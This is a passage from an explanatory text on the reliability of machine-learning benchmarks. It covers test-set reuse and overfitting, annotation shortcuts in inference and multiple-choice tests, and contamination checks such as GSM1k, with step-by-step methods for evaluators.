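| How the pictures were chosen | Average share of workers selecting a picture | Average change in accuracy |
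|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of pictures alone moved accuracy by 14 points, roughly the full range among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. However, the biggest drop came on the version that matched the original test most closely, whose pictures had an average share of 0.71. One possible reason is that a share based on about ten workers is noisy. If the new pool contained more unclear pictures than the original test, some pictures that seemed to match were probably harder than their shares indicated.

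### Kaggle contests

Kaggle's data allow a cleaner comparison, because the public and private test items are usually random parts of one data set, so there should be no distribution shift between them. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In all but five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap was within two points in either direction. The contest with the largest gap had not been split properly at random. The other four had very small test sets (one had 90 public test items) or data from very few sources (one had about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people).

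Roelofs and colleagues looked more closely at the four most popular accuracy contests, one of which had more than 35,000 submissions. Among the top tenth of entries, public scores were about a point too high in one contest and about a point too low in another. The researchers then calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as those they saw. In most cases, large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top entries and least common among teams' first submissions, as we would expect from overfitting. But the submissions were not independent, and with huge test sets even a tiny gap is unlikely to arise by chance.

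They concluded that any overfitting was mild and suggested using at least 10,000 test items to guard against it. They did not study changes in rank, because closely matched entries swap places by chance even without overfitting. Kaggle may also be a favourable case, because contestants know that the private items decide the winner and so have a reason not to tune their entries to the public score. Researchers who publish results on a fixed benchmark are usually not tested on private items afterwards.

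### SQuAD

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built a new version of the SQuAD reading test and ran more than 100 submitted models on it with their original settings. XLNet, the top model, fell from 95.1 to 92.3 F1 but stayed first. One mid-table model fell nine places, but most of the models they highlight moved three or fewer.

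Miller and colleagues found no evidence of adaptive overfitting, although the slope was 0.92, slightly below 1. XLNet's lead over an older model, AllenNLP BiDAF, shrank from 17.9 points on the original test to 15.8 on the new one. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from the new test and the original development set themselves, and their average fell from 95.1 on the original questions to 92.4 on the new ones, nearly the same drop as XLNet's. People cannot have overfitted to SQuAD's test set, so XLNet's lead probably shrank because the new questions, or their gold answers, were harder to match near the top of the scale, rather than because of overfitting.

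Miller and colleagues also built three tests from other kinds of text, using the same procedure:

| Source of the passages | Average drop, models | Average drop, people |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

Models that scored higher on SQuAD still tended to score higher on all three test sets. But XLNet came fifth on the Amazon reviews, four points behind a variant it had narrowly beaten on SQuAD. Someone who used the SQuAD leaderboard to choose between those two for work on customer reviews would have picked the weaker one.

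### CoNLL-2003

In CoNLL-2003, systems mark the names of people, places, organizations and other things in Reuters news from 1996. Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, labelled Reuters articles from December 2020, using the same days of the month as the original test articles. They trained more than 20 models on the original training data and tested them on both the old and new test sets.

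The ranking changed much more than in the other studies. Stanza fell eight places and Flair fell seven, while T5-Large rose eleven. Liu and Ritter attribute most of the losses to the age of each model's pretraining text. ELMo, pretrained on text from no later than 2011, lost 5.7% of its F1 on the new set. When they pretrained it again on news from 2016 to 2019, the loss shrank to 1.4%, and almost all of the improvement came from a higher score on the new articles.

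Each point gained on the old test corresponded to 2.7 points on the new one. Liu and Ritter take this as evidence against adaptive overfitting, but it is weak evidence because many of the better models had also learned from more recent text. In a more direct check, they reshuffled the 1990s articles into new training, development and test sets and retrained the models. Nearly all scored slightly higher on the reshuffled test than on the original. If years of tuning had fitted the models closely to the original test, most should have scored lower on the reshuffled one. But Liu and Ritter tried only one reshuffle and acknowledge that it may have been easier than average, which could hide a small loss.

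In the reshuffling experiment with part-of-speech taggers, by contrast, the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS was only about a tenth of a point, and it mostly disappeared. Large differences between systems can hold up on new data even when small ones do not.

### Why reuse did less harm than it could have

Developers do tune on test sets, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) calls the practice common. But ordinary development differs from the coin-flip attack in several ways.

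*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers of the period made very similar predictions. When two systems give the same answers on most items, chance affects their scores in mostly the same way, so picking the higher scorer exploits little luck. A thousand similar systems therefore offer far fewer chances to overfit than a thousand sets of random guesses. Recht and colleagues add that standard training produces only a narrow range of systems, because nobody submits a network that fails on its own training data.

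Researchers also tend to publish, and build on, only clear improvements. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, calls this the leaderboard principle. Blum and Hardt had suggested the same idea as an informal version of the Ladder. The textbook lists this principle and model similarity as only a partial explanation.

On a test with 1,000 possible classes, such as ImageNet, a random guess is almost never right, so random answer sheets reveal much less about the key than they do on a yes-or-no test. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which studies AI agents that do machine-learning research, describes theoretical work showing that reusing a test set does less damage when there are more classes. It also describes Arora and Zhang's (2021) way to bound overfitting, which is based on how much information it would take to describe a system to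 an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. If 100 bits are enough, the system is one of at most 2^100 candidates. With that number, the formula for fixed systems limits overfitting to about 6 points on a 10,000-item test, however many times people have used the test.

Tuning the settings of a single method often causes no overfitting to the validation score. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed large collections of tuning runs and found no such overfitting in about 60% of them. Neural networks were more prone to it than most other methods.

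### Reiter's suspicion and Hardt's defence

Hardt, who helped develop the Ladder and worked on the Kaggle study, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Researchers put test sets on the internet, although statisticians had said to lock them away. More than 15,000 papers have reported results on CIFAR-10, yet its ranking of popular models largely agrees with ImageNet's. Hardt therefore regards rankings, rather than scores, as the main thing benchmarks contribute to science.

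Reiter and Hardt disagree less than it might seem. Reiter complains that developers tune systems to particular test items, and that many techniques work on only one kind of data. For instance, a technique that helps a telephone system take flight bookings may not help with doctors' dictation. The replications are evidence that tuning to test items doesn't explain most of the progress on large, popular benchmarks. They partly support the second complaint, since the SQuAD models did much worse on Amazon reviews.

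Hardt's defence mostly concerns the ImageNet period. He too thinks rankings of language models are less reliable, for the reasons given earlier. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) reported that he considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

The replications also do not show whether a typical one-point gain is real. A plot of old scores against new ones can follow a straight line over 20 points of progress even if many of the half-point steps are noise. In *train test split*, levon003 (2025) argues from a simulation that benchmarks probably overstate performance by more in practice than in the simulation, because researchers search unsystematically and do not publish their failures.

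Small test sets like Reiter's are a different case because, by the formula for fixed systems, chance can move a score four times as far on 630 items as on 10,000. Apart from some Kaggle contests, the replications all concern benchmarks with thousands of items. Several of the Kaggle contests with unusually large gaps had tiny test sets, and Roelofs and colleagues treated these contests as outliers. That is reasonable when studying typical contests, but it leaves Reiter's example untested.

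The replications also compared total scores, so they say little about hard cores, where even a large change barely moves the total.

Newly collected test items may not be new to a model trained on web text, because its training data may include the articles they came from. Researchers wrote GSM1k, a set of new school mathematics problems, to check whether models had already been trained on the old items.

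Language-model leaderboards also tend to report many scores for each model, which weakens the Ladder's protection. Few submissions set a record on a single overall score, but when readers can weight ten task scores as they like, many more submissions are best under some weighting, and each one reveals something about the test. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, tried to exploit this on four collections of language-model tests. Their attack resembles the coin-flip one. It creates thousands of systems that choose at random which of two real models answers each question, then combines the successful systems by majority vote.

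In one condition, the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score. In the other, it published a submission's task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. The final system came first on the reused items in 49% of trials with the overall score and 95% with the task scores, but it never came first on the held-out items. The attack used 2,048 submissions on one collection and 32,768 on the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

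### How to build a matched new test set

1. Freeze the systems first. Save the exact models, settings and harness, and write down which lead you want to check. Include older systems of different kinds and dates, because you will need them to tell a harder test from overfitting.

2. Draw from the same source and period. Miller and colleagues chose 48 articles from the list of 10,000 that SQuAD's makers had used, left out those already in the public data, and took the text as it stood around SQuAD's release in 2016. If the makers of the benchmark kept any unused items from the original collection, use those instead. They are the nearest thing to a test with no distribution shift.

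3. Repeat the original selection and labelling as exactly as possible, including the instructions, screen layout, pay and checks on workers. Ask the original makers for their code. Mix some old items in with the new ones, without telling the annotators which are which. Liu and Ritter did this, and their labels for the old items agreed with the original ones at 95.5 F1, a sign that they were following the same rules.

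4. Compare the two sets before running any system. Look at length, topics, classes and how often annotators agree. Liu and Ritter found far fewer names in their new set, mainly because the old one contained many tables of sports results. They removed the tables and confirmed that this did not affect their findings. It also helps to have the same people answer a sample from each set. If their scores fall, the new set is probably harder.

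5. Collect enough items. Take the earlier example in which system B fixes 30 items out of 630 and breaks 24. If a new set of 630 items gave the same result, the 95% interval for B's lead would run from −1.3 to 3.2 points, so the new set alone could not show that B is better. The earlier power calculation put the number of items needed at about 6,700. Showing that a lead has shrunk is harder still, because both tests contribute error. With 630 items in each, it would have to shrink by more than 3 points.

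6. Run every system under the same conditions, and repeat the runs if scores vary. Report each system's drop and the lead you set out to check, with its interval. Then compare the pattern with these:

| Result on the new set | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| All systems drop and the lead remains | The new items are harder | Whether people also do worse |
| The newest systems drop more than older ones | Overfitting or exposure to the old items | Fresh random splits, or unused items from the original collection |
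| Systems trained on older text drop more | The language or the topics have changed | The same systems retrained on newer text |
| The lead disappears but total scores hold | The original lead was luck or tuning | The items that the new system had fixed |

7. Tag the new items by the property that made the old ones hard, such as a rare word sense. A random sample will contain few of them, so collect extra and report their score separately from the total.

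8. Keep some of the new items unpublished, and do not use them to choose the next system. Once developers start doing that, the new set begins to wear out in the same way as the old one.

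## Can the items be answered without the ability?

A model's lead can be statistically solid, rest on correct labels and hold up on newly collected items, yet reflect little of the ability the benchmark is named after. The model may be using a shortcut, as the word-sense systems did by choosing the most common meaning. Researchers have studied shortcuts most closely in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

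### How cues get into the data

Each item in natural language inference has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. Researchers built SNLI, a collection of 570,000 such pairs, by showing online workers a photo caption and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypotheses were that at least three people were on the dock (entailment), that the woman was selling sticks to provide for her family (neutral), and that she was not taking money for any of the sticks (contradiction).

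Workers seem to have used quick recipes to write the hypotheses. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for words that were unusually common under one label. Negations such as "nobody" and "never" were associated with contradiction. So were "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Entailed hypotheses used more general words than their premises, such as "animal" for a dog. Neutral ones often added a cause or purpose and were longer. The workers' instructions may have encouraged these patterns. In their example, the entailed sentence described two running dogs as "animals outdoors", and the neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick".

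To see how much one cue can be worth, take 1,000 invented items, half of them contradictions:

| | Contradiction | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis contains "not" | 200 | 40 |
| Hypothesis does not contain "not" | 300 | 460 |

A system that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds "not", and "no contradiction" otherwise, gets 660 items right without reading the premises. The cue also helps a system with some real ability. A system that understands 40% of the items scores 70% if it guesses on the rest, and about 80% if it follows the cue instead.

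An ordinary held-out test can't reveal this, because its items come from the same workers following the same instructions, so "not" is as good a clue there as in the training data. A new test set built to match the original has the same problem, because repeating the procedure more faithfully also reproduces the cue more faithfully. The rule's accuracy would fall to 50% only on a test in which "not" is equally common under both labels.

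### Scoring well without the premise

A partial-input baseline measures the combined effect of all the cues in one part of the input. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only which words and word pairs occur, on SNLI's hypotheses without their premises. It got 67.0% of the test items right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, a similar collection with more varied premises, it scored about 53%, compared with 35%.

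In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural version on ten data sets. These are five of them:

| Accuracy | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Best full system then |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| MNLI (development set for the first two columns) | 35.5% | 55.5% | 80.6% |
| SPR | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
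| SciTail | 60.0% | 66.6% | 77.3% |
| SICK | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |

The baseline did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten data sets, but no better on the other four, including SICK. On SPR, which a program generated from linguists' annotations, it beat the best published system that used both sentences.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test into easy items, which their classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. DIIN, the best of three full systems, scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

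The split supports a weaker conclusion. A system that used the cues exactly as the classifier did would score zero on the hard items, so DIIN must have made good use of the premises. The 21-point gap suggests that it used the cues too, though items with misleading cues may also be harder for other reasons, such as odd phrasing or a wrong label.

### HANS: items on which the shortcut fails

Some shortcuts involve both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. That rule fails when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". But of the MNLI training items to which the rule applied, it gave the right answer for 2,158 and the wrong answer for 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise had a negation that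 the hypothesis lacked, so a system could handle them by adding a second crude rule.

McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set, HANS, to find out. It has 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates and covers three versions of the rule. For each version, the rule gives the right answer on half of the items and the wrong answer on the other half. They tested four systems trained on MNLI, including BERT, a leading language model of the time. BERT scored 84% on MNLI and did as follows on HANS, where guessing would give 50%:

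| The hypothesis consists of | Accuracy where the rule is right | Accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Words from the premise, in any order | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words from the premise | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause of the premise | 98% | 16% |

The other three systems did no better overall. Some of the sentences are tricky for people as well. Three linguists averaged 97%, but online workers averaged 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues had dropped about half of the workers for failing simple control questions. The workers were about equally accurate on both halves of the test (75% and 77%), though, so they were not following the rule.

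McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT with 30,000 extra items built from the HANS templates. Its accuracy rose to about 100% on every part of HANS, while its MNLI score moved from 84.1% to 84.4%. The two versions have nearly the same MNLI score, but their accuracy differs by more than 80 points on the items where the rule fails.

However, the retrained BERT had partly learned the templates. When all the passive sentences in its training items had the answer "no entailment", it got every passive sentence with the answer "entailment" wrong. On another research group's sentences about comparisons, the extra training raised accuracy on the misleading items from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

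### BERT and the argument test

The most extreme result of this period came from a test of reasoning about arguments. Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two background assumptions, or warrants. The system has to pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. For example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. One warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the other is that they all do.

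BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted that BERT could know enough about the world to do this. They gave it the warrants without the claim or the reason, and its best run still scored 71%.

The strongest single cue was again "not". Niven and Kao describe a cue by two numbers. Its coverage is the share of items in which it appears in just one of the two warrants, and its productivity is the share of those items in which that warrant is the right one. A system that follows the cue where it can and guesses elsewhere has an expected accuracy of

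coverage × productivity + (1 − coverage)/2

Over the whole data set, "not" has a coverage of 0.64 and a productivity of 0.61, so relying on it alone would give 57% accuracy. On the test items, the figures are 0.77 and 0.52, which would give only about 52%. BERT must therefore have combined many weaker cues to reach 71%. A researcher who had checked only for "not" would have found little wrong with the test set.

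To remove the cues, Niven and Kao added a copy of every item with the claim negated, so that the other warrant became the right answer. Each warrant is then right once and wrong once, so any method that uses only the warrants scores exactly 50%. Here, BERT's best run scored 53% and its median was about 50%. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That fairly describes what it learned from 1,210 training items full of cues, but does not rule out that it could have learned more from better data.

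### Larger language models on the inference tests

Developers of large language models rarely report scores on natural language inference. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tests six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on five natural language inference datasets, including HANS, SNLI and MNLI. The models did poorly on HANS when given only the instructions but much better with a few solved examples, and larger models generally did better. The researchers also read 40 of the largest Llama model's wrong answers on MNLI and found some ambiguity in every one.

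The improvement on HANS is harder to interpret because the solved examples came from the benchmark data, and McCoy and colleagues had already shown that training on HANS's templates can raise the score even if the model still uses the shortcut elsewhere. An overall HANS score also averages the half of the items where the shortcut works with the half where it fails, and only the second half can show that a model is using it.

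### Multiple choice without the question

For a multiple-choice test, the equivalent baseline is a model given the answer options but not the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four language models this way on three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text). Given a few solved examples, the models did better than always choosing the most common answer letter in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama 2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings but a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answer away.

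Memorization did not seem to be the main cause of the models' success. When Balepur and colleagues gave the models the question with four identical or empty options, so that only a memory of the right letter could help, accuracy was close to the baseline. This test would not detect a model that had memorized the answer's text. When the models had to judge each option separately, they did worse on ARC and MMLU than when they saw all the options together, so part of their success came from comparing options.

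A model can be trained to use such cues much more fully. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without the question. If such a model recognizes the answer on a share s of the items and guesses on the rest with a chance g of being right, its accuracy is a = s + (1 − s)g, so

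s = (a − g)/(1 − g)

Applying this to their results gives the last column:

| Benchmark | Guessing | Accuracy without the question | Share recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Some of these benchmarks were designed to be harder versions of older ones. MMLU-Pro used a language model to help expand MMLU's four options to ten. This makes a random guess less likely to be correct, but it nearly doubled the share of items the small model could answer from the options alone. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag filtered to reduce this problem.

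Where a benchmark had no training data, Chandak and colleagues trained the model on half of the test set, so these figures show how well a model can pick the answer from the options alone after being trained to do so. Without that training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro instead of 41%. The figures don't show how much a leading model uses these cues when it also has the question.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 newer models with and without step-by-step reasoning. All of them scored well above chance when given only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Including the question still raised scores a great deal on ARC and MMLU. On SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions, three models scored nearly as well from the options alone as with the question when they didn't use reasoning. Reasoning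 widened the gap between the two scores, because it helped more often when the models had the question.

The three researchers also read 180 of the models' reasoning texts on ARC to see how they chose answers. Some reasons were shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models used facts about the options, ruled out false options or tried to infer the missing question. When they did this last step and answered correctly, the inferred question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that answering correctly without the question does not always indicate a flaw in the test, since it can draw on the knowledge the test is meant to measure. They could not rule out that some of the questions were in the models' training data, and written reasoning may not reflect how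 a model reached its answer.

One ARC item asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options and still chose the correct answer, the engine, because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. So benchmark makers can sometimes fix an item by making its options more alike.

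### Free-form answers as a replacement

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, which removes the multiple-choice options. The model under test answers in its own words, and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as a reference answer. This is easier than judging an answer without a reference because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem.

One study compared several ways of marking answers with the true results on difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark whose answers a program can check. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, a small model that matched answers to a reference scored 0.97. A much larger model that judged answers without a reference scored 0.72, and multiple choice scored 0.26. In most of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the true result, the model got the item right with the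 options but couldn't answer it without them.

Switching to free-form answers also changed some rankings. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores fell by more than 20% and the best model reached 60%. Shortcuts are only one reason for such a fall, because answer options also let a model guess correctly by luck or check its working against the list.

Many questions cannot be converted this way. For example, "Which of the following is true?" has no answer without the options. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that two people judged specific enough and that had a single correct answer. This removed more than half of the questions and increased the proportion about science and mathematics. They did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving vague answers or several answers at once, and they suggest also reporting multiple-choice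 scores as a check.

### A cue can exist without being used

A hypothesis-only score of 69% does not prove that full systems also ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether such systems do. They took items that a simple classifier or a hypothesis-only model had answered correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the rest of each item so that a different label became correct. For example, one hypothesis has a little girl riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is walking an ox in a green field, and in the new one she is riding it through the Sahara.

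The full system, RoBERTa, was right on about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI items. If it had relied only on the hypothesis, it would have kept its old answers and got nearly all of them wrong, so it clearly used the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but their results include one exception, an accuracy of 42% on items changed from neutral to entailment. RoBERTa scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test. The 18-point difference may come partly from cues that still pulled it toward the old answer and partly from the rewritten items being harder.

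In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) found that whether systems use the whole input depends on the data set. They replaced each premise with one from a random other item, which nearly always leaves two unrelated sentences, and counted how often a system gave up its earlier answer of "entailment" or "contradiction". Systems trained on MNLI gave it up only 47% to 82% of the time. Systems trained on the second version of SQuAD, which includes unanswerable questions, changed their answers about 98% of the time or more, even though models given only part of the input did well on both data sets.

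Accuracy was a poor guide to this behaviour. With more solved examples, GPT-3 became more accurate on MNLI, but the share of answers it changed fell from 93% to 62%. Adding randomly paired sentences to the training data of another model, T5-large, raised the share of answers that model changed from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

A system can also pass this check without being able to judge entailment. One that answers "entailment" whenever the two sentences share their words would pass easily, because random pairs share few words, but it would fail on HANS.

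### A failed baseline can miss a cue

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, give a simple example of a cue that no partial-input baseline can find. They put one code word in each premise and one in each hypothesis:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
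| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so neither sentence alone helps predict the label. A system that sees both sentences can look up the answer without understanding English.

Feng and colleagues found something similar in real data. A BERT model given only SNLI's hypotheses scored 70.1%. When they added the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving 15% of the items it had previously missed. With the noun "camera", for instance, it correctly marked "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, apparently because children in photo captions smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues count this as a shortcut, but some gains from the extra noun may not be shortcuts. If the noun is "guitar" and the hypothesis mentions an instrument, the model may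 have made a valid inference.

GoldenSwag shows the same danger in a multiple-choice test. It looked better than HellaSwag when researchers prompted a model with the options, but worse when Chandak and colleagues trained one. A low baseline score rules out only the cues that baseline could have found. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out that a high score does not reveal which cues produced it.

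### How to check a gain for shortcuts

1. **Run the baseline.** Choose a part of the input that nobody should be able to do without, such as the premise, the question or the image. Remove it from every training and test item, train a new model on what is left, and test it. For a language model, try prompting as well, but do not rely on a low score from prompting alone. Repeat this for each part of the input and, as when choosing hard items, use a model unrelated to the systems under comparison.

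2. **Subtract the baseline from the score.** A score well above chance may be barely above the baseline. In the third round of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), whose makers collected items designed to defeat current models, a RoBERTa model scored 43.0%, and a version with only the hypotheses scored 41.5%. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which applies similar checks to models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, points out that the difference between the two scores equals gains minus losses. Gains are items that only the full system gets right, and losses are items that only the baseline gets right. Both are worth reporting.

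Suppose the 630-item test used earlier has four options per question, and an options-only baseline gets 300 items right. System A gets 504 right, including 264 of those 300. It answers 240 items that the baseline missed and misses 36 that the baseline got right, so its margin is 204 items. That margin does not measure A's ability, because A may also have understood many of the 264 items that both got right.

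3. **Split the items by whether the cue points the right way.** If the cue is a known one, such as "not", sort the items by it directly. Otherwise use the baseline's answers. Suppose the 30 items that system B fixes and the 24 it breaks divide like this:

| | Items | A correct | B fixes | B breaks | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 300 | 264 | 18 | 4 | 278 |
| Baseline wrong | 330 | 240 | 12 | 20 | 232 |
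| Whole test | 630 | 504 | 30 | 24 | 510 |

About 110 of the baseline's 300 correct answers would be lucky guesses, according to the formula for guessing. An evaluator can separate lucky guesses from the other correct answers more cleanly by running the baseline several times with the options in a different order and keeping only the items it gets right every time.

4. **Compare the two systems within each group.** Nearly every system does better where the baseline is right, so a single system's drop between the groups proves little. Here B gains 14 items where the options give the answer away (p = 0.004) and loses 8 where they do not (p = 0.22). The loss could be chance, but there is no sign that B is better at questions that require reading the question.

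5. **Change the cue and run both systems again.** The split shows only that B's gain and the cue go together. To find out whether B uses the cue, edit some items so that it points to a wrong answer, as Srikanth and Rudinger did by hand, or move the cue while leaving the correct answer as it was, as in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. If B then loses its lead over A on the edited items, the lead probably came from the cue. If B keeps it, look for another explanation, including the possibility that B has seen the original questions and answers.

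## Had the model seen the answers, or found them during the test?

Contamination means that a model was exposed to test items or their answers, either in training or during the test. A contaminated model may recall an answer that the benchmark's makers expected it to work out.

How much this raises a score depends on what the model could do anyway. Suppose it would solve a share p of the items unaided, and exposure supplies the answers to a share m of all items, easy and hard alike. Its score is then

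p + m(1 − p)

Exposure adds only m(1 − p), because it makes no difference on items the model would have solved. The same leak therefore inflates scores most on hard tests. If m is 20%, a model that could solve 95% of the items gains 1 point, one that could solve half gains 10, and one that could solve a fifth gains 16.

### Four kinds of exposure

Most public test sets are on the web, where developers collect much of their training text. A model can pick up more from that text than copies of the test items.

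| What the model met | How it raises the score | A check that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of items and answers | Recall | Any check by outsiders who cannot search the training data |
| Reworded or translated copies | Recall of the same answer in other words | A search for overlapping words |
| Practice on similar tasks | Familiarity with the format and the usual steps | Removing every copy and paraphrase of the test |
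| Answers found during the test | The model needs no prior knowledge | Any inspection of the training data |

Developers usually look for copies of test questions by word overlap, deleting any training document that shares a run of, say, ten consecutive words with the test. Rewording easily defeats this method. One problem in the GSM8K mathematics test has James writing a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week and asks how many pages he writes in a year. A reworded copy might have Ana sending two friends three pages each, every Monday and Thursday. The answer is still 624, but the texts share no run of more than a few words. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues (2023) in which training on rephrased items raised a fairly small model's score to GPT-4's level on the test.

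Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) add in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* that removing exact duplicates can leave behind fragments of solutions, online discussions of the test items, and text that other models wrote from those items.

Keeping a test private prevents copies and paraphrases from spreading, but Angulo and colleagues point out that it doesn't block the other ways a model can come across the answers. For instance, a model may not have seen a private genetics test but may have seen the published case reports used to build it. Similarly, a question about a future event no longer tests forecasting if the model's training text includes the outcome.

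### GSM1k: new problems in the old style

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for contamination by having people write GSM1k, a new counterpart to GSM8K. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took a set number of steps to solve, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded problems on which the answers differed. After matching the size of the answers to GSM8K's, the team kept 1,205 of 2,108 problems.

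They also checked whether the two sets were equally hard. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets, but this is a weak check because models that old solve so few problems. If anything, the new set is slightly easier, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a drop in a model's score.

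| Models | Result on the new problems |
|---|---|
| Phi and Mistral families | Lower for almost every version and size |
| Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families | The same pattern, but weaker |
| Gemini, GPT and Claude models, and Mistral Large | Little or no drop |

The largest drops were about 8%. For a model that scores around 80%, the margin of error on the difference between the two tests is roughly 3 points, so a small drop in one model is weak evidence. The same drop in nearly every model of a family is stronger evidence. Even the affected models could do much of the mathematics. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

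The leading models may have avoided a drop because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula above also supports this explanation, since a model that could solve 95% of the problems unaided would gain only 1 point from having seen a fifth of them, too little for these tests to detect. GSM1k therefore shows that GSM8K scores were about right for the leading models, but it doesn't show that these models had never seen GSM8K.

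A drop doesn't prove that a model had memorized the test, either. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to the text of GSM8K, since models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Models that gave it a higher probability also tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest drops, gave the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models gave it a high probability and hardly dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Adaptive overfitting and training on similar problems can also cause a drop.

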